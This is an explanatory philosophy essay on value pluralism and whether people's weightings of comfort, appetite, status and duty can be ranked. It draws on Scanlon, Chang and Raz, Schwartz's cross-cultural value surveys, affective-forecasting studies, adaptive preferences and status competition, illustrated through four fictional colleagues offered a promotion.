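# Value pluralism and whether different people's values can be ranked

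## What does it mean to rank people's values?

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can't all be reduced to one. Value monism holds that there is only one, usually taken to be pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) lists W. D. Ross and Bernard Williams among the pluralists and many utilitarians among the monists. People also differ in what they value, with some caring most about comfort and others about appetite, status or duty. A related question is whether one person's way of balancing these can be better than another's, or whether each makes sense only from the standpoint of the person who holds it.

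Suppose a firm offers four colleagues the same promotion, with longer hours and more prestige. Each has an ailing parent, and accepting would leave less time for that parent.

Helen turns the post down because she is already worn out by six o'clock. She decides by comfort, which covers rest, ease, safety and freedom from pain or strain. Frank accepts because the work excites him and he wants more of it. He decides by appetite, which covers the desire for things people crave and enjoy, such as food, drink, sex, novelty or an absorbing task. Denise accepts for the title. She decides by status, which covers rank, recognition and the esteem of other people. Karl turns the post down because somebody has to take his father to the clinic, and he thinks it should be him. He decides by duty, which covers what people owe to others, whether family, employers or strangers.

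Helen and Karl make the same choice for different reasons, so an onlooker can infer little about their values from the choice alone. Each of the four also gives some weight to the other three considerations. Helen might well accept the post if it added two hours a week instead of twelve. The four differ in their weighting, that is, in how much of one value each would give up to gain some of another.

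A person's weighting usually depends on a frame, the outlook from which they see some things as mattering more than others. Their concerns, experience, upbringing and concepts all shape this frame. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, writes that people view the world through a "framework of reasons", which their own aims and values largely shape. Suppose that Denise's father lost his job when she was ten and the neighbours stopped calling. To her, a job title looks like protection, while Karl sees a line on a business card. Knowing this makes her weighting easier to understand, but doesn't by itself make it right.

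### Values, weightings and lives

The claim "Duty matters more than status" ranks two values in the abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes abstract values, such as liberty, from the things that bear them, such as a career, and people often shift from discussing one to discussing the other. The strongest abstract ranking is what the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. He also describes a weaker relation, discontinuity, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates both by comparing using one's limbs with eating chocolate. If the use of limbs trumps chocolate, then even the use of a little finger outranks all the chocolate in the world. If the two are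 discontinuous, a vast amount of chocolate could outrank the use of the little finger, but no amount could outrank the use of, say, the big toe.

It is hard to believe that duty trumps status, because then returning a borrowed pen on the promised day would outweigh a lifetime's recognition. Any more believable ranking leaves open how much of each value is at stake, which is what a weighting is a view about. So two people can agree that duty ranks above status and still disagree about the promotion.

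Ranking whole lives is different again, because how a life goes depends on much that no weighting of values controls. Frank's new division may close within a year while Denise's flourishes. Their lives would then differ in quality even if their weightings were equally sensible, and someone with a foolish weighting may be lucky. Some philosophers also assess a life by its overall shape, so that one which begins badly and ends well is better than one with the same goods in the reverse order. Scanlon finds such claims intelligible and perhaps true, but doubts that they matter much as a guide to living. They concern how the parts of a life fit together, so we can't use them to judge how well someone weighed comfort against duty in a given week.

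### Better in what respect?

Two things can only be compared in some respect that applies to them. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, because taste doesn't apply to either. When someone calls Karl's weighting better than Denise's, they could mean that it is correct, that it is good for the person who lives by it, or that it gives that person a stronger claim on other people's help.

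A weighting is correct if it gives each consideration the importance that there is reason to give it. A weighting is permissible if a person can hold it without making a mistake, which is a weaker standard because more than one weighting can meet it. The nearest idea in Scanlon is choiceworthiness, which concerns what a person has reason to choose, all things considered. He distinguishes this from how admirable a life is. A life of sacrifice may be admirable partly because of what the person gives up, but whether anyone should choose it is a separate question.

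A person's well-being is what is good for that person. It includes more than good material conditions, and Scanlon thinks it also includes more than pleasant experience. His example is someone who is happy only because he doesn't know that his seemingly devoted friends are frauds. That life is worse for him than an equally happy one with real friends.

Suppose Karl has wanted this promotion for ten years. Refusing it may be the correct choice and still leave him with a worse life. Scanlon describes a very similar case, in which a person gives up a valued ambition to help his family. His new life may contain more joy and less stress than the old one would have, and it can also be the more choiceworthy life. He has still made a sacrifice, because he will never accomplish what he set out to do.

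Scanlon's own account complicates this. He holds that success in one's rational aims, such as being a good son, is part of well-being. If Karl has that aim, refusing the post also does him some good, and how much he loses on balance depends on the place each aim had in his life. The two senses of "better" remain distinct, but what is good for Karl depends partly on what he rightly cares about, so nobody can work out his well-being without consulting his values. Scanlon also argues that people deciding how to live have little need to know where their own well-being stops and their other aims begin. Karl thinks about his father without considering how looking after him contributes to the quality of his own life.

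Claims on others are distinct from both. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguishes subjective standards for comparing people's claims, which rest only on the preferences of the people affected, from objective standards, which don't. His best-known case is a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that the man's stronger preference for the monument gives a stranger as much reason to help him build it as to help him eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from the stranger. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, quotes the passage in an argument about cash transfers and in-kind benefits, and thinks it is badly mistaken. Scanlon himself thought that people do seem to use objective standards, but that the reasons for doing so looked inconclusive and possibly circular.

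The same pattern appears in the office. Karl asks a colleague to cover an afternoon so that he can take his father to hospital. Denise asks for the same afternoon so that she can collect an award, and she wants the award more than Karl wants anything that month. Most people would help Karl first. That doesn't show that Denise is wrong to prize the award, or that the afternoon would do Karl more good than it would do her. Few people would call comfort the noblest of the four values, yet if Helen is in pain, her claim to relief is about as strong as such claims get. We can also have good reason to help someone towards a life that is worse for them. Scanlon imagines a person with good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser despite some loss of well-being, and thinks that friends and family may have reason to help.

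### Can a pluralist believe in one right weighting?

A monist about pleasure thinks that quiet evenings, exciting work, a title and a father's company are valuable only as sources of pleasure. The monist can still give the four colleagues different answers about the promotion, because people take pleasure in different things. A pluralist thinks that at least some of the four goods matter in their own right.

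Pluralists often appeal to regret. Karl can be sure that he chose rightly and still be sorry about the lost post, which would be odd if he had simply taken more of a good over less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Thomas Hurka with a monist reply. If the choice is between five units of pleasure for one person and ten for another, the ten are better, but it still makes sense to regret that the first person got nothing. The encyclopedia responds that this isn't moral regret, since on the monist's view nothing of moral importance has been lost. The monist's reply at least shows that regret alone doesn't prove pluralism. Chang suspects that the whole debate depends on how to count values, and she sees little progress on that question.

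People often take pluralism to mean that everyone may weigh the values in their own way. It doesn't, and a deliberately crude formula shows why. Let the worth of an option be

worth = a × comfort + b × appetite + c × status + d × duty.

Pluralism is the view that the right-hand side has several terms, none of which reduces to another. Whether a, b, c and d have one correct setting for everybody is a separate question. A pluralist can say that they do, and that Denise has set c too high.

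Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* makes the point more carefully by distinguishing weak pluralism from strong pluralism. Weak pluralism says that more than one property can make a thing good, so one thing may be good because it is pleasant and another because it is beautiful. G. E. Moore held a view of this kind. He thought that all good things have the same goodness in different amounts, so we can weigh them against each other. Strong pluralism says that goodness itself comes in several kinds, none of which reduces to another. Tucker thinks that strong pluralists must give up weighing across those kinds, so only weak pluralism fits the formula comfortably.

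Many pluralists who reject such a sum still think there are right answers. Some follow Aristotle and appeal to practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what a situation calls for without adding anything up. Griffin proposes a single scale of worth to a person's life, which he insists is not a further value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that practical wisdom risks being a mysterious faculty and that Griffin's scale risks turning back into monism. These are real difficulties in explaining how anyone could find the right weighting, but they don't show that all weightings are equally good.

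Pluralism alone does not imply that differences between people's values are permissible. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, supplies a further premise that would support this conclusion. He holds that reasons commonly make several options eligible without requiring any of them, and the person then simply chooses. If so, Helen and Denise may both be free of error. But a pluralist could reject this view of what reasons do. It is also more convincing for some choices than for others. Picking a pear over a banana on a whim is fine, but settling a sick father's care that way seems less acceptable.

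Relativism is the view that a value judgement is true or justified only relative to the standards of a person or group. It is easy to confuse with Raz's position, but the two differ. Someone who thinks that Helen's and Denise's weightings are both permissible can hold that this is true for everyone, including Karl, even if his own standards condemn Denise. A relativist thinks the answer depends on whose standards are applied. Pluralism implies neither relativism nor Raz's position.

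### Ordering without a unit

The formula also required measuring comfort and duty in the same units, which many pluralists deny is possible. Their denial implies less than people tend to think. The classic illustration is a square.

The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but Greek mathematicians of the Pythagorean school found that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Suppose one did, n times into the side and m times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that m and n have no common factor. Pythagoras's theorem gives m² = 2n², so m is even. Writing m as 2k gives n² = 2k², so n is even too. Then m and n share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption. The Greeks could therefore order the two lengths without having a unit that measured both.

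Two values are incommensurable, in the sense Chang recommends, when no common unit measures how much better one thing is than another. It may still be possible to rank them. Karl can judge that a last summer with his father matters more than a new title, even if he can't sensibly say whether it matters three times as much or thirty. Philosophers call two things incomparable when they can't be ranked at all. This is a much stronger condition, and whether it ever holds between two lives is a separate question.

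As Chang points out, the square is an imperfect model, because its side and diagonal do have a common scale. Mathematicians now place both lengths on the scale of real numbers, with the side at 1 and the diagonal at √2. A monist might hope for a richer scale of value too. The example still shows that one can know the order of two things before having a common scale for them.

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different senses, which causes much confusion. Raz calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, as revised by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), adopts this wider definition, whereas the 2021 text preferred the narrower one, the lack of a common unit of value. Tucker denies that values can be ranked without such a unit. He compares different kinds of goodness to heat and intelligence,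 which nobody can rank against each other, and argues that any respect in which kinds of goodness could be ranked would itself be a supervalue, which would bring back monism. Chang answers that a more comprehensive value can have the others as parts without replacing them, which would allow ranking without a common unit.

We may have to give up the idea that a weighting is a fixed rate of exchange. David Wiggins, another pluralist, describes values as incommensurable when there is no general way to trade them off across all the situations where both are at stake. In that case, Karl could not write down how many hours with his father are worth a given rise in rank. He would have to judge each case as it came, and he could still get one wrong.

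## How differently do people weigh comfort, appetite, status and duty?

Psychologists who study values mostly ask people how important each value is as a guide in life, then compare the answers. They rarely ask how much of one value people would give up for more of another, so the answers fall short of a weighting, but they come from hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries.

### What people rank and rate

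The social psychologist Milton Rokeach designed a survey in the 1970s that researchers still use. Each person ranks two separate lists of 18 items. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) describes one list as goals and the other as ways of behaving. The goals include a comfortable life, pleasure and social recognition. Because people rank the items, they can't put both pleasure and social recognition first. But the items closest to duty, such as being responsible, helpful or obedient, are on the second list, so people never rank them against comfort.

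Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist in Jerusalem, started from Rokeach's items and built the survey that most researchers now prefer. In its original form people rate 56 or 57 items one at a time, from 7 (of supreme importance) through 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my principles). Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, sorts such items into ten values and argues that the conflicts and compatibilities between them give the whole set a structure, which psychologists draw as a circle. In order round the circle, the ten are:

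- self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself)
- stimulation (excitement and novelty)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (prestige, and control over people and resources)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms), with tradition beside it
- benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to)
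- universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature), which is next to self-direction again

The circle describes correlations between values. People who rate one value highly, relative to their other ratings, tend to rate its neighbours highly too and the values opposite it low.

Appetite has a fairly clear place on the circle, across hedonism and stimulation. Status covers achievement and power, although power includes control over money and people, which Denise may not want. Smallenbroek and colleagues tested Rokeach's items on answers from 6,768 Dutch people, split into ten subsamples, and the item "recognition, status" grouped with achievement rather than power in all ten. For Denise, a title is a form of protection, which fits the circle rather well because power and security are next to each other.

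Duty is more scattered across Schwartz's value types. He counts "honouring parents and elders" under conformity, although looking after a father sounds like benevolence. Keeping up a religious custom belongs to tradition, and what people owe to strangers belongs to universalism. Comfort fits worst because its parts are separated on Schwartz's circle. Ease is closest to hedonism and safety belongs to security, with achievement and power between them. In the Dutch data, "a comfortable life" fell clearly in the hedonism region in only five of the ten subsamples. Self-direction matches none of the four considerations, and people in most countries rate it near the top.

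### An order shared across nations

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi asked whether different nations rank the ten values similarly. Their main evidence came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, ranging from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 in Finland. They repeated the analysis with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. The table gives the average ratings from the 13 nations, arranged by the rough mapping above.

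| Consideration | Nearest of Schwartz's values, with average rating |
|---|---|
| Comfort | security 4.38, hedonism 3.73 |
| Appetite | hedonism 3.73, stimulation 3.08 |
| Status | achievement 3.85, power 2.35 |
| Duty | benevolence 4.72, universalism 4.42, conformity 4.19, tradition 2.85 |
| None of the four | self-direction 4.42 |

Benevolence came first on average in all three sets of samples, and power came last. But tradition, which is also a kind of duty, came ninth of ten in the national samples, so we can't conclude that people everywhere put duty first.

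To measure agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's average ratings of the ten values with those of the other nations in the same set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups of ratings rise and fall together exactly. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

The main exception was the black African samples, from countries such as Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda. People there rated conformity highest on average and self-direction unusually low, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The correlation for Ugandan students was only 0.57. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the cause is large households, averaging more than ten members, where life goes smoothly only if everyone follows shared rules, but they did not test this.

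The samples probably overstate how much people around the world agree. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, a comparison of 268,992 people in 95 countries, found that highly educated people are culturally closer to Western countries than their less educated compatriots are. Teachers and students are nearly all highly educated. The 13 national samples avoid most of this problem, but none covers a black African population. The South African sample consisted of employed white people in one town, and it matched the common order more closely than any other, at 0.97.

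A value's rank can also depend on a single survey question. In Dutch data from 2012, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that self-direction ranked second of ten values in the European Social Survey but fifth in the World Values Survey. Only the European Social Survey included a question about making one's own decisions and being free. Benevolence ranked first and power last in both surveys.

People can rank values in the same order and still weight them quite differently. American students put benevolence first and power last, like students elsewhere, but they rated hedonism 0.70 points above the international student average and universalism 0.48 points below it.

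### Differences between neighbours

Correlations between national averages can't show how much people in the same country differ. If half a country rated duty 6 and status 2, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 4, even though nobody rated either value 4.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at individuals as well, using three sets of data:

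- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries

They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and reject the strong claim that culture determines values. Only conformity looked likely to be a value that members of a culture share as a culture. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explains on average only 2–12% of the variation between individuals.

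That percentage is a ratio of variances:

share explained by country = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within them).

A standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out people are. Even if differences between countries account for 12% of the variance, a typical country's average is only about a third of a standard deviation from the overall average (√0.12 ≈ 0.35), while a typical person is nearly a full standard deviation from their own country's average (√0.88 ≈ 0.94). So someone who knows only Karl's nationality can predict very little about how he rates duty.

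Some of the other 88–98% is measurement error rather than real disagreement, because some people answer carelessly and each value is measured with only two or three questions. Smallenbroek and colleagues report internal consistencies between 0.18 and 0.62 for their indexes, where 1 would be perfect, and think most are comparable with those of Schwartz's own surveys. Averaging over a thousand people cancels most of this error, so it inflates the variance within countries far more than the variance between them. People in the same country therefore probably differ somewhat less than the figures suggest.

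In more recent World Values Survey results, the share of variation explained by country depends heavily on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, analysed answers to 243 questions, mainly from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for about 31% of the variation on sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied by country. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used surveys from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries have drifted apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. They found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which seems to have grown in some and shrunk in others.

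### Centring the ratings

Some people tick high numbers on any scale. Suppose Karl rates comfort, appetite, status and duty at 5, 4, 3 and 6, while his sister Ruth rates them at 3, 2, 1 and 4. To centre these ratings, a researcher subtracts each person's mean from their answers. Karl's mean is 4.5 and Ruth's is 2.5, so both have centred ratings of 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and 1.5.

GESIS, a German institute for social science data, recommends centring when comparing value priorities in the European Social Survey. The theoretical reason, according to Smallenbroek and colleagues, is that values guide behaviour through their importance relative to one another. Schwartz and Bardi made a similar correction to whole samples, shifting each sample's average to about 4.

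Centred scores show a person's priorities, but not whether one person cares more about everything than another. Ruth may avoid high numbers, or she may care less than Karl about comfort, status and their father alike, and the centred scores can't distinguish the two. This is a small loss when studying how people weigh their values, but it would be a serious one when comparing how well off Karl and Ruth are.

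Centred scores also need careful reading because each person's scores always add up to zero. If their father gets worse and Ruth raises duty from 4 to 6, her mean rises to 3 and her centred score for comfort falls from 0.5 to 0, although she rates comfort the same as before. The gaps between scores don't measure how much of one value a person would give up for another.

### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

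Two people can give duty the same rating while one thinks of driving a father to hospital and the other of obeying him. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical examples differed between countries and also varied a good deal within them. In a second study of 677 people, participants could usually match an example to the right value even when only people from another country had thought of it. People in different countries seem to agree more on what a value means in the abstract than on the behaviour they associate with it. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less.

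Statisticians have a formal test for part of this problem, called measurement invariance. They model a person's answer to a question as

answer = τ + λ × (strength of the value) + error,

where λ is how strongly the answer tracks the value and τ is the starting level of the answers. The weakest form of invariance, configural, requires only that the same questions belong to the same values in every group. Metric invariance requires λ to be equal across groups as well, which lets researchers compare how a value relates to, say, age or voting. Scalar invariance adds the requirement that τ be equal. Without it, people in two countries could care equally about obedience while those in one answer half a point higher out of politeness, and the national averages would then show a difference in values that doesn't exist.

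Value scales often pass the weaker tests and fail the last one. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews work on the 21-question version in the European Social Survey. Researchers had to merge some neighbouring values on the circle, leaving only seven they could separate. Those seven passed the metric test across countries but not the scalar one. In *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note that many researchers consider exact invariance unrealistic across so many groups. They compare the exact test with an approximate one, which tolerates small differences in τ and λ.

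Comparing national averages requires scalar invariance, so small gaps between countries deserve little trust. The broad order of values is harder to dismiss, because differences in politeness or translation would have to produce a gap of more than two points between benevolence and power, in the same direction, in nation after nation. Fischer and Schwartz also tested whether response habits or a tendency to judge oneself against one's neighbours could explain their results, and ruled out both.

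### Common weightings and correct ones

These surveys rely on self-reports, and people may say they value benevolence more than they do. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings correlate with behaviour as expected, including voting, choice of occupation and cooperation. That is decent evidence that the ratings reflect what people care about, but people can care about things in the wrong proportions.

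Suppose perfect measurements showed that 95% of people put duty above status. Denise's weighting would be rare, but its rarity wouldn't prove that she was mistaken or that the majority was right. To call her weighting mistaken, a critic would need a reason why status deserves less weight than she gives it.

Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the shared order doesn't give a reason to think the order is correct either. They propose that groups do well when members cooperate, work productively and get some satisfaction for themselves, so parents and teachers instil the values that help with this. If that is right, people would rate benevolence highly whether or not it deserved the rating. The same explanation makes it hard to dismiss the African samples as mistaken. People in large, crowded households may have good reason to prize conformity, and being in the minority doesn't show that they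 are wrong.

Agreement about values counts for more when people reach it independently, as when witnesses who have never met describe the same car. But people learn values from their families, schools and one another, so a million matching answers may reflect far fewer independent judgements.

How rare a weighting is also depends on the population. American students rate achievement about half a point above the international student average, so Denise would stand out less among them than on most other campuses. Rarity therefore doesn't make a weighting mistaken, since hers would become less rare if she moved to an American campus, without any change in her values.

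## When is a difference in values a mistake?

Denise's weighting is easiest to criticise on grounds she already accepts. Suppose she wants the title because she thinks it will protect her from redundancy, but the firm always cuts its newest managers first. She has made a mistake by her own standards, and a critic can show this without settling how much status is worth.

David Hume thought desires could go wrong in hardly any other way. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he calls a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. On his view, once Denise knows about the redundancies, any remaining desire for rank is beyond rational criticism. Correcting her belief may also change little about what she values. She stops caring about this particular title, but she still cares just as much about security, which is why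 she wanted the title. False beliefs mostly distort the value people place on means, so two people could correct all of theirs and still disagree about ends.

People also act against their own judgement. Frank thinks he should be asleep by midnight, but at two he is usually still playing online chess. He is failing by his own standards, though his weighting may be fine, since he already thinks that sleep matters more. His behaviour gives a misleading picture of his values. In other cases, the judgement is mistaken. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn wrongly believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and finds that he can't do it.

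People also mispredict how an outcome will feel, and they stop wanting things because they can't have them. These errors are harder for the person making them to notice.

### Predicting how an outcome will feel

Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. Their errors are about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

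In 1998 Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues studied a decision similar to Denise's. They asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the years after getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post). Former assistant professors who had already been considered for tenure reported how happy they actually were.

| | Won tenure | Failed to win it |
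|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, predicted | 5.90 | 3.42 |
| Years 1–5, reported | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| Years 6–10, predicted | 5.65 | 4.97 |
| Years 6–10, reported | 5.82 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected a gap of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The reported gap was about 0.5, too small to be statistically significant, although only seven people in the sample had failed to win tenure within the previous five years. Students made a similar error about break-ups. Those who had never been through one expected their happiness to be 3.89 two months afterwards, while students with a recent break-up reported 5.42.

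These comparisons involve different people, and those who care least about tenure may be the most likely to be denied it. So Gilbert and colleagues also followed the same people over time. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted their happiness would be 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Across the three studies, people overestimated the lasting effect of bad outcomes much more than the lasting effect of good ones. If the same is true at work, there is more reason to doubt Helen's dread of the new post than Denise's hopes for it.

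Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual method exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. A researcher asks people to imagine an election result and predict how happy they will feel "in general". Most take this to mean how happy they will feel about the result. Afterwards the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election, and so compares answers to two different questions.

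Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. McCain supporters who were asked about their general happiness after Obama's victory had predicted feeling much worse than they did, by 1.44 standard deviations. Among those asked how happy they felt about the victory itself, the error was only 0.05. The researchers then pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. After a delay, people had overestimated their general feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations and their feelings about the event by 0.37. When people were asked about the event straight afterwards, the average overestimate was about zero.

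Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, object that this analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified and miscoded others, and pooled conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, report that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections would raise the 0.37 to 0.53 and the near-zero figure to 0.35 or 0.50. They reject much of the recoding and point out that the 0.37 is based on only seven studies.

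They also ran a new experiment. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, and averaged 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the article and answered immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading and answering averaged 2.93. It seems that people can predict a feeling fairly well while their attention is on its cause, but that the feeling weakens quickly once their attention moves. Preliminary findings from Lench and Levine, in a grant abstract on Grantome, are similar. People overestimated how often and how long they would have a feeling, but predicted its intensity far more accurately.

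Both camps accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, which is the error that matters most for Denise. She may be right that the title will delight her whenever she thinks about it, but overestimate how often she will think about it. That counts against her weighting only if she wants the title for how it will make her feel. If she wants her colleagues' recognition for itself, she still has that reason even if the title pleases her less than she expects. The findings are even less relevant to Karl, since he takes his father to the clinic for reasons other than expecting to enjoy it.

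### Comfort and sour grapes

The losing voters in Texas also misjudged how their opinion of George Bush would change. Before the election they rated him 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to think no better of him if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.60.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes a belief about the grapes, but Elster is more interested in desires that change in the same way, through a process that people neither notice nor control. He contrasts this with a deliberate effort to want only what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. He uses adaptive preferences to criticize utilitarianism. If only satisfied desires matter,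 then keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them.

Suppose the firm had twice refused Helen a promotion before this offer, and she then came to find ambitious people faintly ridiculous and to want nothing more than evenings at home. Her love of comfort would be rather like the fox's contempt for the grapes it couldn't reach. If she had instead spent three years in a demanding post, slept badly throughout and given it up, her preference would rest on experience. She might give comfort the same rating on Schwartz's questionnaire in either case.

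Adaptation can also lead people to ask for too little comfort. The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who have long been deprived often limit their desires to what seems possible and learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for years. The men earned more and could be promoted to easier work. Jayamma didn't complain, because she thought that was how things were.

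Jayamma may not have been wrong by her own standards, since she knew what the men earned. Nussbaum's criticism depends on a list of capabilities, such as bodily health, that she thinks every person is entitled to. Nussbaum may well be right about the list, but she is then appealing to more than what Jayamma accepts.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders against deciding too quickly that someone's values are mistaken. A woman might serve her husband and sons first and eat what is left. She may value her own health a great deal, but judge that following the custom keeps her children housed. A visitor who concluded that she doesn't value her health would then be wrong. Her choice could be a reasonable bargain, and the fault would lie in the options open to her.

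The two cases differ in what the fox and the woman think while the option is closed. The fox denies that he is missing anything, while the woman knows exactly what she is giving up. Improving the options and seeing whether the preference changes wouldn't tell the cases apart, because the fox would eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch, and the woman would eat properly if it were safe to.

### Wanting without liking

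Appetite can go wrong by not matching what an animal enjoys. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has studied this mismatch, mostly in rats. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, so researchers can use this reaction to measure liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make no effort to eat and will starve even when food is within reach. But they still lick their lips if an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths. Mice bred to have extra dopamine work harder for sweet food than ordinary mice but show no more sign of enjoying it.

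Berridge concludes that the brain systems for wanting and liking are partly separate. He and his colleague Terry Robinson have proposed that addictive drugs make the wanting system more sensitive, so a user may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

If Frank checks a betting app forty times a day, expects to enjoy it each time and hardly ever does, his appetite is fairly clearly mistaken, because the strength of his craving is poor evidence of what betting gives him. He could find this out by noting how he felt after each bet. His appetite for absorbing work may be just as strong, but he comes home from work cheerful and would say so in a diary.

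Wanting something without enjoying it isn't always a mistake, though. Mountaineers spend weeks cold, sick and frightened, and many go back the following year. They may care more about reaching the summit than about how the climb feels. So Berridge's distinction can show that Frank's betting is a mistake, but only because he bets for enjoyment.

### Status races

In 1998 the economist Sara Solnick and the health researcher David Hemenway published a survey of students and staff at Harvard. They asked respondents to choose between two societies with the same prices. In one, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000. In the other, the respondent earns $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. About half chose the first society, where they would earn less but rank higher.

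The choice was hypothetical, and Harvard isn't a typical community. But Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, asked people in France similar questions and got mostly consistent results. How much people care about rank also depends on what is being compared. Solnick and Hemenway, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, found that people cared most about relative position for things like attractiveness and intelligence, and least for holidays, health and safety.

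Someone who chooses the $50,000 hasn't necessarily made a mistake. They give up half their income for rank, and may do so knowingly. Problems arise when many people want rank at once. Suppose Denise and a rival, Omar, both want a single senior post. Each values the post at 10 and counts working every weekend as a loss of 3, in whatever units they use for their own choices. If only one of them works weekends, that person gets the post. If both do or neither does, the firm tosses a coin, so each one's chance is worth 5.

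| | Omar rests | Omar works weekends |
|---|---|---|
| **Denise rests** | Denise 5, Omar 5 | Denise 0, Omar 7 |
| **Denise works weekends** | Denise 7, Omar 0 | Denise 2, Omar 2 |

Denise does better by working weekends whatever Omar does. She gets 7 rather than 5 if he doesn't work, and 2 rather than 0 if he does. The same is true for Omar, so both work and end up with 2 each, when both could have had 5. Neither has a false belief, a bad forecast or a weak will, and each has chosen as well as possible given their weightings. They need an agreement, or a rule from the firm, that neither will work weekends, not a correction to their weightings.

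In Harvard Magazine, Hemenway and Solnick make a similar point about cosmetic surgery. If everyone has it to look better than other people, everyone pays for surgery that benefits no one. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such competition causes large, tangible losses for people who can't easily avoid them. He proposes a remedy modelled on government charges on polluters.

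Denise could still be mistaken about status in more ordinary ways. She might seek the title to win the respect of colleagues who already respect her, or of people whose opinion she thinks worthless. She makes no such mistake if she wants recognition for good work from people who can judge it.

### Duty and the deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill thought that even duty is open to this sort of criticism, although the dutiful person is thinking of others. In a 1973 essay on servility, he described a wife who is wholly devoted to serving her husband. *How would you respond to the deferential wife scenario?*, a forum thread, quotes the passage. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his job, counting her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. When she forms interests of her own, she treats them as less important than his. She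 is also happy, and tells her critics that nobody is trampling on her rights.

Hill objects that the deferential wife doesn't understand, or doesn't take seriously, her standing as her husband's moral equal. He accepts devotion and putting someone else first, since a person can knowingly give up something they are entitled to, but he thinks the wife doesn't see that she has anything to give up.

This suggests a way to separate two versions of Karl who would look the same to an onlooker, because both drive their father to the clinic every week. The first does it because his parents always treated his time as worth less than his sister Ruth's, and it has never occurred to him that she could take a turn. The second goes even though he knows that he could ask Ruth and that he would be within his rights to refuse now and then.

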